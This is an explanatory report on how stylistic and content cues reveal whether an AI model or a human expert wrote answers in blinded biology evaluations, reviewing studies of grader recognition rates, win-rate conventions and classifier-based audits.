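# Stylistic cues that reveal AI-written answers to graders in blinded biology comparisons

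## What a blinded comparison of biology answers measures

A blinded comparison of biology answers tests how much biology an AI model knows. Evaluators put the same question to a language model and a qualified person. A grader with expertise in the subject then judges the answers without knowing their source, meaning whether the model or the expert wrote each one. Hiding the source, called blinding, is meant to make the grader judge only the biology. Removing names may not be enough, because any difference between the two sources' writing can be a cue to who wrote an answer, including length, layout, hedging and even completeness.

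Evaluators bring in experts because a bare score is hard to interpret. A model that gets 60% on a set of hard laboratory questions could be mediocre or better than most PhD holders, depending on the questions. *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI* (Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen) describes how the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, builds such comparisons. Experts with ample time and web access give roughly an upper bound on human performance, while hurried novices are closer to ordinary users. When participants earned a base rate per answer and a bonus for each correct one, some gave brief wrong answers to hard questions and moved on, so a short expert answer may reflect either confidence or the pay scheme.

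Biology gets particular attention because knowledge that speeds up ordinary research could also help someone do harm, and governments want to know when a model's advice reaches specialist level. Multiple-choice questions are easy to mark but measure this poorly, because a model can find the right option by ruling out the wrong ones, and people rarely give a chatbot a list of options when they ask for advice. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen therefore rely mostly on open-ended questions, with answers of 100 to 400 words.

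The drawback is that no answer key settles the mark. *Long-Form Tasks* (Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink) notes that a laboratory task often has many published protocols, and an expert chooses among them based on experience, cost and available equipment. An answer can also reach the right broad conclusion while misreading the evidence or omitting an important caveat. Software that checks for matching words grades such answers poorly. Language models can grade them cheaply, but *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) still treats expert graders as the gold standard and cites evidence that model judges have agreed poorly with experts in specialized fields.

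Pencharz and colleagues asked models for instructions to modify the chloroplast DNA of petunias, then gave experts a sample of the answers that an automated grader had rated feasible. The experts downgraded more than 70% of them. Both used the same written criteria, which required an answer to name the vector (the DNA carrier) it used, but the automated grader applied that requirement more leniently. The sample was small and covered only one plant, but it shows that graders can score many answers differently because they interpret one criterion differently.

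### Pairwise comparison and rubric scoring

In a pairwise comparison, the grader sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one or calls a tie. OpenAI used this format in 2024 for biology answers from its o1 model. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) describe the method more fully, but outside biology, in *GDPval*. They took tasks from 44 occupations and asked professionals in each to rank unlabeled work, some by models and some by people. On the 220 tasks graded this way, they sampled each model three times and had three graders judge each sample, for nine comparisons per task and model. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the time.

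That figure is a win rate, the share of pairwise comparisons that one source wins, and it depends on how ties are counted. For a model with W wins, T ties and L losses, Patwardhan and colleagues' headline figure is (W + T) / (W + T + L). *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) follows the same rule but uses the more exact name "win-tie rate". *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026), whose annotators chose which of two responses better showed a set of values, uses W / (W + L) and reports ties separately. If a model wins 40 of 100 comparisons with experts, ties 20 and loses 40, the first rule gives 60%, which could be reported as the model beating experts. The second rule gives 50%. Counting only outright wins over all comparisons gives 40%, which could be reported as the model losing to experts.

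Win rates also depend on how strong a preference must be to count as a win. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), which compares AI systems, includes an analysis that counts a win only when the grader strongly preferred one answer. All the win rates fell under this rule, but the pattern between systems remained.

In rubric scoring, the grader scores one answer at a time against a written list of criteria, each worth points. *LifeSciBench*, by Liu, Ho and colleagues, has 750 life-science tasks with about 25 criteria each. The score is the share of available points awarded, and 70% counts as a pass. Pencharz and colleagues use a ladder from 0 to 10 on which each level requires everything below it, and an answer scoring under 5 lacks an essential component. They also tally points separately, because two answers can get the same ladder score while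 differing a lot in everything else.

A rubric works without a second answer to compare, and it gives more information about how good an answer is than a preference alone. But it limits the grader to the criteria its author thought of in advance.

### One question, two answers

A harmless question shows how the formats behave. A plasmid is a circular piece of DNA that biologists use, among other things, for genetic engineering. A miniprep is the routine way of extracting it from bacteria: break the cells open with a lysis buffer, spin away the debris, catch the plasmid on a membrane in a small column, wash it with a buffer containing ethanol, and release it into a little liquid, a step known as elution. Suppose someone asks why a plasmid miniprep gave a low yield. Both answers below are invented. The expert-written one runs to about 70 words:

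> You probably overloaded it. Past about 5 ml of dense overnight culture, the lysis buffer can't fully lyse the cells, and you lose plasmid with the debris. I'd drop to 3 ml of fresh culture (under 16 h), with the antibiotic still in. Then I'd check that somebody added ethanol to the wash buffer, because people forget. If it's a low-copy plasmid, this yield may be normal, and you could pool a few preps. I wouldn't bother changing the kit.

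The AI-written one runs to about 190:

> Low plasmid yield from a miniprep can have several causes. Here are the most common ones to check:
>
> - **Culture condition:** Cultures grown for too long contain dead cells and degraded DNA. Use a fresh overnight culture, ideally 12–16 hours old.
> - **Antibiotic selection:** Without the right antibiotic, bacteria may lose the plasmid. Confirm that yours is correct and still active.
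> - **Incomplete lysis:** Too many cells can overwhelm the lysis buffer, so that plasmid stays trapped in the debris. Consider using less culture and mixing gently but thoroughly.
> - **Plasmid copy number:** Low-copy plasmids naturally give less DNA. You may need to process more culture.
> - **Wash buffer:** If the wash buffer lacks ethanol, DNA may wash off the column.
> - **Elution:** Apply the elution buffer directly to the center of the membrane and wait at least one minute before spinning.
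>
> In summary, low yield usually results from problems with the culture, lysis, wash or elution. Checking these steps one at a time should help you identify the cause. It is important to note that yields vary between kits and strains. If the problem persists, consider consulting the kit manufacturer's troubleshooting guide.

The two answers share most of their biology. Both include too many cells, an old culture, missing antibiotic, missing ethanol and a low-copy plasmid (one that each bacterium carries in few copies). The AI-written answer adds a useful elution tip, but only the expert guesses which cause is most likely. The opening and closing lines of the AI-written answer contain almost no biology and total about 70 words, as many as the expert's whole answer.

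Suppose a ten-point rubric gives three points for overloading, two each for the state of the culture, the ethanol and the copy number, and one for elution. The expert gets nine points and the model gets ten. The expert's bet gets no points unless the rubric includes it. In a pairwise comparison, graders could reasonably prefer either answer, because one might value the bet more and another the elution tip.

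### Two distortions

A grader may recognize the bulleted answer as a model's, perhaps from its bold labels or the phrase "It is important to note". A grader who distrusts chatbots then looks for errors and marks the vaguer bullets down, while one who has come to rely on them reads the same bullets generously. In both cases, the grader's expectation changes the score of the same text. This distortion depends on what the grader believes about the source, even if the belief is wrong, so a human expert who likes bullet points can be marked down in the same way.

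The second distortion doesn't depend on the grader's beliefs about the source. Six labeled causes look more thorough to a grader than one dense paragraph. If the grader gives extra credit for the 70 words of framing, that shows a length preference, a tendency to score longer answers higher when the relevant content is equal. Tidy layout can earn extra credit in the same way. Credit for the elution tip is not a distortion, because it rewards biology content.

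Graders may still recognize the source of an answer when names are hidden, because the text itself contains clues. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model identifiers from filenames but did not change the style or content of the samples. They acknowledge that graders may still have worked out where the samples came from, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok. How often expert graders can do this with biology answers is an empirical question.

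Hiding names does not prevent the second distortion, because graders who don't know the source still see how long and how neat each answer is. In the same comparison of professional work, Claude Opus 4.1 stood out for formatting and layout and GPT-5 for accuracy, and Claude came first. That may be fair for a slide deck, where appearance matters, but it would be a poor way to rank two explanations of a failed miniprep.

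Rubrics probably reduce the effect of polish more than the effect of expectation, since a well-written rubric awards no points for neatness. Graders still have to make borderline calls, such as whether "consider using less culture" counts as identifying an overloaded prep, and both expectation and polish can influence those calls.

Changing one thing at a time separates the effect of graders' beliefs about the source from the effect of length. If graders see the same miniprep answer but are told that a different source wrote it, any change in score comes from their beliefs about the source. If those beliefs stay fixed and the answer is padded with empty sentences, any gain comes from length. The distinction matters because the two effects can cancel. If models and experts were equally good, an undistorted win rate would be 50%. If suspicion of AI lowered the model's win rate by 8 percentage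 points and a preference for length raised it by 8, the published figure would still be 50% and appear undistorted. Trimming the long answers but leaving in the telltale phrasing would then lower the figure to 42% with no change in the biology.

### When the better answer is itself a cue

The two answers compared so far have been close on content, but the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* suggests this is no longer typical. The report draws on two years of government testing, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), and covers models released up to October 2025. Its biology set has more than 280 open-ended questions, on which people with PhDs or equivalent experience scored 38%. Models scored about 40% below that baseline in 2022 and first passed it in early 2024. The best now score up to 60% above it, or roughly 61% in absolute terms.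 On biology troubleshooting questions, such as the miniprep question, experts scored 44% and the best systems scored almost 90% higher, or a little over 80% in absolute terms.

Language-model judges scored the troubleshooting answers, not blinded human graders, so the results do not directly measure how experts would react to the same texts. Such judges can have biases. The institute checks for them, and Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen earlier found no sign that automated graders favored their own output.

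A model can also beat experts on short questions and still give a lot of wrong advice. The best model that Liu and colleagues tested passed only 36.1% of their longer tasks. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues re-examined transcripts from a 2025 laboratory trial and found that models had often given participants incorrect advice, and that accuracy had improved by 2026.

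Still, a lead this large limits what blinding can achieve, because if AI-written answers are right more often, being right is evidence of the source. If we treat the biology scores, crudely, as the share of answers that are fully correct, the model gets 61% right and the expert 38%. A grader who sees equal numbers of each and guesses "AI" for every correct answer and "expert" for the rest would name the source correctly (61 + 62) / 2 = 61.5% of the time. On troubleshooting, the same strategy gives about 70%. This grader uses no stylistic cues, only the ability to tell good biology from bad, which is why experts are hired to grade.

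So a grader who identifies the source more often than chance may not have noticed anything about style. Evaluators also can't edit out this cue without changing the result. Cutting the elution tip from the bulleted answer would make the two miniprep answers harder to tell apart, but it would also remove the model's one extra rubric point.

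## How AI-written and expert-written answers differ on the page

Graders can see most cues before judging any biology, and length is the easiest to measure. Bulla, Scocco and colleagues (2025), in *Chatbots versus retina specialists in answering real-world retina questions*, took questions about eye disease that viewers had posted on a Brazilian YouTube channel and collected answers in Portuguese from retina specialists and four chatbots. One chatbot, ConsensusGPT, pairs ChatGPT 4.0 with a database of scientific articles.

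| Source | Median words | Middle half of answers (words) | Median reading ease | Median completeness (1–3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 47 | 36–63 | 25.8 | 2 |
| Gemini | 97.5 | 75–142 | 20.1 | 2 |
| ChatGPT 4.0 | 154.5 | 131–206 | 12.3 | 3 |
| Claude 3 | 194.5 | 175–225 | 14.2 | 3 |
| ConsensusGPT | 239.5 | 164–284 | 11.0 | 3 |

The researchers told the specialists to be concise and prompted the chatbots to be relatively succinct. Gemini's answers were still so long that the researchers switched it to a short-response setting, and even then its answers were about twice as long as the specialists'.

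Reading ease is a much weaker cue. The score combines sentence length and syllables per word, with higher numbers for easier text. The specialists' median still fell in the hardest band of the scale, and the middle half of their scores (12 to 38) overlaps the range for every chatbot. The chatbots date from spring 2024 and the questions came from patients, so the exact ratios may not hold for current models or laboratory questions.

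Layout varies more from model to model. In the sample answers that Bulla and colleagues print, Gemini's longer answers are strings of labels and colons, while ChatGPT's and Claude's are ordinary paragraphs. Some layout cues come from the way evaluators collect answers. An expert typing into a plain text box can't make words bold, and a model's formatting marks may show up there as stray asterisks. Typing errors usually point to a person, because models rarely misspell words.

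### Words and grammar

Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, gave six models roughly the first 500 words of thousands of human texts, asked for 500 more in the same style, and compared the output with what the human had written next. GPT-4o used present participial clauses ("Use less culture, *ensuring complete lysis*") 5.3 times as often as the human writers. It used nominalizations, which are nouns built from verbs or adjectives ("a *reduction* in culture volume"), 2.1 times as often. Versions of Llama 3 that had not been trained to follow instructions stayed closer to human rates, so this training probably causes much of the difference.

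Vocabulary is the best-known sign of AI use in biomedical writing. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2024) identified 379 words, from "delves" to the plain "these", that became markedly more common in abstracts after chatbots arrived. Such words are now poor evidence that a model wrote a particular text, because so many scientists write with a chatbot's help. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) used each word's trend from 2018 to 2022 to predict how common it would be without chatbots. "These" was predicted to appear in 33% of abstracts in December 2025 but appeared in 50%. Even if every chatbot-edited abstract contained the word, at least (0.50 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) = 25% of abstracts must have been chatbot-edited. Using many of the words together, the study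 estimates that 89% of full papers had chatbot editing.

An expert who reads this prose every day may pick up its vocabulary without ever using a chatbot, or may deliberately avoid those words. Holzwarth and colleagues consider both effects possible and don't know which is stronger. The size of the cue probably also depends on which experts the evaluators recruit. Before 2023, the marker words were much rarer in papers from countries where most people aren't native English speakers, so an unaided expert from one of those countries may write less like a model than a native speaker does, at least in vocabulary.

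Newer models still write differently from people, though the specific habits have changed. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (Clark, Martin and Mahowald, 2026) compared nine recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6, with human dialogue, technical forum posts and student essays. All nine used rare word pairs more often than people did, and more often gave an inanimate subject a verb that normally needs a living one, as when code "swallows" an error. Opus 5.5 had less of the hard-to-read phrasing than its predecessor, Opus 5, in 19 of 21 comparisons, with clearly separate error ranges in eight. A checklist of telltale phrases can therefore go out of date with one model release.

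Software can still tell the sources apart very well. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, asked language models to judge who had written a document, without labeled examples. Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully AI-generated texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human ones. On a smaller sample, GPT-4o judged the prose correctly 55% of the time and Claude Fable 5.2 did so 94% of the time. Both read the same documents, so the gain comes from better detection rather than more obvious AI writing.

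Models also differ from one another. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026), six models formed separate clusters even though each was asked to imitate particular human reviewers. Cues found in one model's answers may therefore be missing from another's.

### Hedges, disclaimers and refusals

A hedge qualifies one claim, as in "you probably overloaded it", while a disclaimer covers the whole answer. Models differ in how often they hedge. Reinhart and colleagues found that GPT-4o used softening words such as "barely" and "nearly" more often than the human writers did, while every version of Llama 3 used them less often.

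Disclaimers have become a weak cue, at least in medicine. According to *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025), the share of answers to medical questions with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025. The 2022 figure comes only from GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the rate for GPT-4 was already down to 16.5%. Experts write disclaimers too. In the retina study, a 14-year-old who had pointed a laser at one eye asked what to do about a blurred spot, and one specialist's entire answer was to see an ophthalmologist.

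A refusal reveals that an answer came from an AI, because an expert who has agreed to take part has little reason to write "I can't help with that" in reply to a question about a plasmid. Evaluators should keep refusals away from graders, count them as a separate outcome and report the number. Dropping them without comment changes which questions the comparison covers. Reinhart and colleagues removed refusals and unusably short outputs, keeping only the texts that all six models had continued properly. That left 8,290 of 12,000 texts, but this loss was acceptable because they were studying style.

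### Completeness, references and first-hand detail

The most direct evidence on how complete AI and expert answers are in biology comes from *Artificial intelligence can match domain experts in evidence extraction and critical appraisal* (2026). For each of 24 papers on whether a particular virus contributes to breast cancer, three experts and four models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered the same questions. The models often listed many observations where the experts gave one or two key points.

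The researchers checked 75 sets of long answers by hand. In 62 sets, GPT-5 made a point that the paper supported and none of the three experts had mentioned. It made no factual errors about the papers in any of the sets. In 67 sets, it left out something an expert had included, but that count compares one model with three experts combined, so some omissions were almost inevitable. Most omissions were minor, and the more serious ones concerned methods. Models often failed to comment on sample size and were less likely than experts to point out possible errors in a paper.

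The models' long answers also overlapped more with one another than the experts' answers did. When asked for a study's limitations, the models tended to give the same list with small adjustments, while each expert picked out something different. One such list looks thorough to a grader, but a grader who has read twenty may recognize it and realize that a model wrote the answer.

Part of this contrast may come from the task. The questionnaire typically took a person more than two hours per paper, which encourages short answers. The researchers also point out that longer answers have more chances to overlap. The finding still matters for blinding because graders see short answers regardless of the cause.

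References can suggest either a human or an AI writer. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) found that dates were more typical of human scientific text, because models are less likely to supply references and often delete them when asked to improve a draft. But in the retina study, a ConsensusGPT answer cited a 2007 paper and gave its exact case counts, while the printed specialist answers named no sources. A model connected to a search tool may well cite more than an expert writing from memory.

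First-hand detail is harder to count. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) used pronouns as a proxy and found half as many in essays that people wrote with a language model, which the researchers interpreted as a loss of argument from personal experience. Even when asked for minimal edits, models cut pronouns by 31–56%. The laboratory equivalent of such argument is the remark about ethanol in the expert's miniprep answer, "because people forget". The word "I" alone is weak evidence of a human writer, since Patwardhan and colleagues noticed that Claude often wrote in the first person.

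### Which cues an editor can remove

A practical way to test whether a cue is purely stylistic is to imagine the answer without it. If a competent reader would then do something different at the bench, or be more or less confident in a claim, removing the cue has changed the content. Most cues turn out to be a mix of style and content.

| Cue | An editor can remove or change | An editor has to leave |
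|---|---|---|
| Length | Framing sentences and repeated points | Additional causes, steps and reasons |
| Layout | Bullets, bold type and heading style | The order of steps and any ranking |
| Disclaimers | Generic advice to consult someone | Safety steps that this procedure needs |
| Hedging | Stock openings such as "It is important to note" | Uncertainty that the evidence warrants |
| Vocabulary and grammar | Most ordinary wording | Technical terms and exact instructions |
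| Typing errors | Misspelled everyday words | Wrong units, quantities or names |
| References | Citation format | The source offered for a claim |
| First-hand detail | Some uses of "I" and "we" | The observation and how the writer knows it |
| Completeness | Nothing | All of it |

Caveats are the hardest differences to classify as style or substance. Suppose someone asks why a PCR, the standard method for copying a stretch of DNA, produced nothing, and the answer ends, "The best temperature depends on which enzyme you use." The temperature matters because PCR relies on primers, short pieces of DNA that must attach to the target. Models routinely add sentences like this, and this one is true. It doesn't help someone who has used the same enzyme successfully with these primers for years, but it may explain the failure if they have just switched to an enzyme that works best with a higher attachment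 temperature.

An editor needs to know the biology and the question, and can't work from a list of banned phrases. If the editor is unsure whether to cut a caveat, it should stay. Leaving it in may weaken the blinding a little, but cutting it could change which answer is better.

In other cases, an edit that seems purely stylistic changes the content. Deleting the heading "Most likely cause" removes the writer's ranking. If an expert types "50 ml" where the protocol needs 50 µl, correcting the typo would improve the answer, because a reader who followed it would use a thousand times too much. "In my hands, warm buffer gives a better yield" shows that the evidence is one person's experience, but if it is shortened to "Warm buffer gives a better yield", it sounds like an established fact. The specialist's advice to the 14-year-old was the whole answer, though it would count as a disclaimer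 at the end of a long one.

Even complete control over wording might not hide an answer's source. Desai and colleagues also tested stories that people had written in their own words from a model's ideas. Claude Fable 5.2 attributed the ideas to a model 98% of the time, but Gemini 4 Argon did so only 30% of the time. The effect is probably smaller for laboratory answers, because writing fiction allows far more freedom than explaining a failed miniprep. But the choice of which causes to mention is an idea in the same sense, and rewording the answer doesn't change that choice.

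### An audit before grading

Evaluators can look for these differences before any grader sees an answer. They can start with a table that has one row per answer and columns for word count, bullets, headings, hedges and first-person pronouns per 100 words, disclaimers, references, typing errors and the number of distinct points. Someone other than the graders should count the points. Each model needs its own comparison, because pooling models can hide a pattern that appears in only one model's answers.

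In the retina study, at least three quarters of the specialists' answers had 63 words or fewer, while at least three quarters of each chatbot's had 75 or more. A grader who labeled answers over 70 words AI-written and the rest expert-written would therefore have been right about at least three quarters of the answers from each source.

Experts also differ from one another. To account for this kind of variation, *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) divides the average difference between AI and human text by the normal variation between two consecutive human passages. Evaluators can adapt this by having two experts answer some of the same questions. If the experts' answers typically differ by 30 words in length and the model's differ from theirs by 120, the model's difference is four times the normal difference between experts.

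The last step is a simple classifier, which can pick up several small differences that add up. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, used logistic regression on 14 plain features such as sentence length, punctuation and vocabulary. For features x₁ to x₁₄, the estimated probability that a text is AI-written is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + b₁₄x₁₄)),

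where fitting the model to labeled texts sets the weights b. Accuracy exceeded 90% in every type of writing, including answers from Reddit forums such as r/AskScience. It fell to 79% for one generator, GPT-OSS 120B. The two most dependable features were lexical diversity (how varied the words are) and entropy (how evenly a text spreads its use of them), both higher in AI text. Simple versions of both measures change with text length, so evaluators should compute them on excerpts of equal length.

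AI-written scientific prose can be harder to tell from human writing. A regression in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* scored only 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

A classifier's score for telling AI-written answers from expert-written ones means little unless it comes from questions left out of the training data. Both answers to a question should go into the same set, training or test, or the classifier may learn the topic rather than the style. If one expert wrote a third of the answers, it may learn that person's habits, so evaluators should also test it on experts whose writing was not in the training data. Reinhart and colleagues' classifiers were typically 93–98% accurate on a second, similar collection of texts, but accuracy dropped sharply on research abstracts written by an older model.

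Classifier scores are noisy in small comparisons. With 40 questions and 80 answers, a classifier that guesses at random will usually score between about 39% and 61%, so a score of 60% is weak evidence that AI-written answers can be told apart from expert-written ones.

Fitting the classifier twice, once with only the features an editor could change and once with the content features added, helps show how much of the difference editing could remove. If layout and disclaimers alone give 90% accuracy, editing could remove much of it. If they give 55% and adding the number of distinct points raises accuracy to 80%, most of the difference is in the content and editing won't help much.

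A language model can serve as an additional check. Desai and colleagues spent $27 running GPT-6.1 Sol over 1,000 documents. The output of such models includes the passages behind each classification, which can reveal a cue that nobody thought to count. However, the documents in that study averaged 751 words, and a 50-word expert answer gives a detector much less text to work with.

### Why a classifier's success doesn't show that graders would notice

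Graders may miss stylistic differences that a classifier can detect, because they are reading for errors in the biology and usually get no feedback on who wrote what. They also don't count clauses or calculate entropy, while a classifier is trained on labeled examples solely to tell the two kinds of answer apart. Dentella, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human* that differences in style may not always be visible to an untrained eye.

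In the retina study, Claude 3's answers were about four times as long as the specialists', and the 70-word rule would have identified at least three quarters of them as AI-written. Yet the two graders, both retina specialists, attributed Claude 3's answers to a person in 18 of 40 judgments. They did so in only 4 of 40 for ConsensusGPT, whose answers were not significantly longer than Claude 3's, so something other than length must have shaped their guesses, perhaps the citations.

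Graders may still be able to identify AI-written answers when a classifier scores poorly, because they can notice features that the table doesn't include. One of Gemini's answers to a patient ended by explaining how to give accurate and ethical information "to your patients", which addressed the ophthalmologist who wrote the prompt instead of the patient. A grader who read to the end would probably notice this mistake, though a word count wouldn't reveal it.

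## How often expert graders recognize AI-written answers

Published recognition rates for expert graders range from chance to almost perfect. Much of the closest evidence comes from medicine, where researchers have asked doctors to distinguish colleagues' answers from those written by chatbots.

### Doctors judging medical answers

The highest rate comes from Hannover Medical School in Germany, where a drug information center answers questions from hospital staff. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025) entered 70 of these questions into ChatGPT-3.5. They then showed three physicians each question with the center's answer and the chatbot's, in random order and without giveaways such as "I am an artificial intelligence". A resident with one year of experience picked out the chatbot's answer 69 times out of 70. A resident with four years' experience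 and a specialist with 23 years' experience picked it out every time.

Answer length gave these evaluators a strong clue to which answers came from the chatbot. The chatbot's answers had a median length of 186 words, compared with 77 for the physicians', because the researchers set no length limit on the chatbot. The evaluators were also co-authors of the study and may have known of earlier work in which chatbot answers were about four times as long as physicians'.

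The chatbot also gave much worse advice. Between 33% and 56% of its answers contained factual errors, depending on who checked them, and one described tazobactam, a drug given with antibiotics, as a sedative. The evaluators preferred the physicians' answers in 207 of 210 comparisons, so a grader who ignored style and guessed that the worse answer was the chatbot's would have been right almost every time. Krichevsky and colleagues did not examine which features evaluators used to recognize the chatbot, and their figures can't separate the effect of style from that of quality.

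Graders recognized AI answers less reliably in a study where the experts' and the model's answers were about equally good. Dennstädt, Schmerder and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Evaluation of a Medical Large Language Model*, collected 50 questions from European radiation oncology departments. Three senior specialists and OpenBioLLM-70B, a version of Meta's Llama 3 tuned for medicine, each answered every question. The doctor who had submitted the question then saw the four answers in random order and marked each as human or AI. These reviewers correctly identified 72% of the model's answers and 78% of the experts'.

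Those percentages make the reviewers look better at spotting AI than they were. They correctly labeled about 36 of the 50 AI-written answers, but they also labeled about 33 of the 150 expert-written answers as AI. Nearly half of the answers they called AI-written were therefore written by experts. Their overall accuracy was about 76.5%, while a reviewer who called every answer human would have scored 75%. When the two sources contribute different numbers of answers, accuracy on each source is more informative than overall accuracy.

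The prompt told the model to be very brief, but its median answer was 35.5 words, about twice the experts' median of 17. The longer an expert's answer was, the less likely reviewers were to recognize it as an expert's, apparently because they treated length as a sign of AI.

### Essays and exam questions

In *Assessment of Large Language Model Performance* (2025), Mehta, Haddad and colleagues found that assessors at Cleveland Clinic's medical school could not tell AI-written answers from students' answers. The ten essay questions covered preclinical subjects such as immunology and renal biology, making this the closest of the studies to biology. Ten experts graded one question each. Each read four or five answers that students had written before chatbots were available, plus two from Bing Chat, which ran on GPT-4. The researchers asked them which answers were AI-written only after they had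 finished grading.

The assessors correctly identified the source of 36 of the 68 answers (53%). They labeled 9 of the 20 AI-written answers (45%) and 21 of the 48 student answers (44%) as AI-written, so their labels were almost no help in telling the two apart.

One assessor got all seven answers right, and another got all seven wrong despite using AI detection software. Random guessing would produce seven wrong answers only once in 128 tries, so the second assessor may have sorted the answers perfectly but swapped the labels. An average near 50% can therefore include graders who noticed a real difference but drew opposite conclusions from it.

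Five physics markers at Durham University did slightly better than chance at telling GPT-4's essays from students'. *Evaluating AI and human authorship quality in academic writing through physics essays* (Yeadon, Agra and colleagues, 2024) compared short essays on the history and philosophy of physics, which averaged 287 words for GPT-4 and 284 for students. Each marker read 60 submissions of five essays each, half of them AI-written. The markers' accuracy in identifying the source ranged from 57% to 68% and averaged 62%.

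Graders recognized AI-written text somewhat more often in pairs of longer texts. In *Detecting Artificial Intelligence–Generated Versus Human-Written Medical Student Essays*, Doru, Maier and colleagues (2025) paired 18 German term papers by medical students with papers that ChatGPT-3.5 wrote from the same titles and outlines. They gave both versions the same font and layout but did not edit the wording or citations. Thirty-five academics, 22 from medicine and 13 from the humanities, each received two pairs and had a week to decide which paper in each pair was the chatbot's. They chose correctly in 48 of 69 decisions, or 70%. Doru and colleagues cite a similar experiment with psychology essays, in which 140 college instructors also scored 70%.

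Multiple-choice questions give graders much less evidence of who wrote them. In *Can AI Write MCQs?*, Alnomasy, Alrashedi and colleagues (2026) asked 27 nurse educators to judge 50 exam questions, half from GPT-4 and half from other educators, all in one standard template. The educators identified the source correctly 51.4% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance even with 1,350 judgments. But experts had refined the GPT-4 questions before anyone rated them, so the study did not test raw model output. The published article also still contains drafting notes, including a placeholder for a missing citation, so its figures warrant some caution.

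The best performance on recent models came from people hired because they often used language models for writing, rather than for their subject knowledge. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025), five such annotators labeled 300 English nonfiction articles as human-written or AI-generated. Their majority vote was wrong on one article, although they had received no training or feedback. The AI-generated articles came from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-pro, and the researchers had paraphrased some of them or "humanized" them, meaning reworked them to pass as a person's writing.

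A majority vote can be more accurate than its individual members, though. If their mistakes were independent, five people who were each right 93% of the time would be right 99.7% of the time by majority vote, which is about what these five achieved. The individual figure is therefore the right benchmark for a biology comparison in which one grader reads each answer. Pooling helps less when graders misjudge the same texts. Five independent markers at 62% would reach about 72% by majority vote, but when Yeadon and colleagues averaged their five markers' ratings, accuracy was only 65%. With 60 submissions, that gap could be noise, but shared mistakes could also plausibly explain it.

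### What graders said they noticed

Graders mostly explain their guesses by style, even when they know the subject well. Participants in the study by Doru and colleagues gave 187 reasons, only three of which concerned errors in the content. They mentioned repetition 22 times, 20 of them to criticize the text they took to be the chatbot's. They also associated the chatbot with monotonous sentences and a smooth but superficial style, and students with spelling mistakes, specialist terms and inconsistent citations. Writing style was also the most common reason given by the medical-school assessors, whose guesses were no better than chance.

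Graders sometimes judge an answer's style by how they expect a professional to write. In *Doctor AI?*, a geriatrics pilot by Moore, Magnante and colleagues (2024), a single clinician tried to find the chatbot's answer among three from colleagues. The researchers had told the chatbot to match the average length of the clinicians' answers. The clinician singled out one answer because it did not sound like a trained professional's, and others because they contained too much "internet information", were a little more general than the rest, or recommended online resources that older patients might struggle to use. The clinician also wrongly suspected a colleague's answer because it began with "yes", which seemed an unlikely way for a clinician to start.

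A biologist might react the same way to the miniprep answers. "I wouldn't bother changing the kit" sounds like someone with lab experience, while anyone could have written advice to consult the manufacturer's troubleshooting guide. Trimming both answers to the same length doesn't remove that difference.

Still, a convincing reason may not lead to a correct guess. Doru and colleagues found that repetition, redundancy and weak coherence strongly influenced what participants believed about a text but did not reliably predict whether they were right. The physics markers grew suspicious of em dashes and numbered lists. In the AI-written submission they caught most often, only one of the five answers was formatted as a list, with stray asterisks where bold type should have been, but this was enough to give the submission away. The AI-written submission they caught least often kept using "we".

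Graders' confidence is a slightly better guide to whether they are right than the reasons they give. Physics submissions that markers rated "definitely AI" were AI-written about 67% of the time, compared with 52% for "probably AI", so even the most certain ratings were wrong about a third of the time. In the German study, participants who felt fairly sure were right in 73% of decisions and those who felt unsure in 62%, but that difference could easily be chance.

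### How length and presentation change the rate

Differences in length probably explain some of the gap between Hannover and Durham. In Hannover, the chatbot's answers were about 2.4 times as long as the physicians', while the physics essays in Durham were practically equal in length. But the two studies also differ in model, subject and format, so comparing them provides only weak evidence. Dennstädt and colleagues found better evidence in a link between longer expert answers and misidentification, because it comes from the same reviewers working on the same task.

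Graders don't always use length to identify AI-written answers. In the retina study, they often mistook Claude 3's answers for a person's, although Claude's were much longer. A grader can't tell that an answer is too long without knowing how long an expert's answer should be.

Seeing two answers side by side solves that problem, because the grader only has to decide which is more like a machine's. Signal detection theory, a standard mathematical model of such judgments, shows how much this helps. Suppose that each text gives the reader an impression of how machine-like it is. These impressions vary with a standard deviation of 1, and AI-written texts score d higher on average. A reader who judges texts one at a time, and sets the cutoff halfway between the two averages, is right with probability

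Φ(d/2),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. With a pair, the reader picks the more machine-like text. The difference between the two impressions averages d and has a standard deviation of √2, so the probability of being right is

Φ(d/√2).

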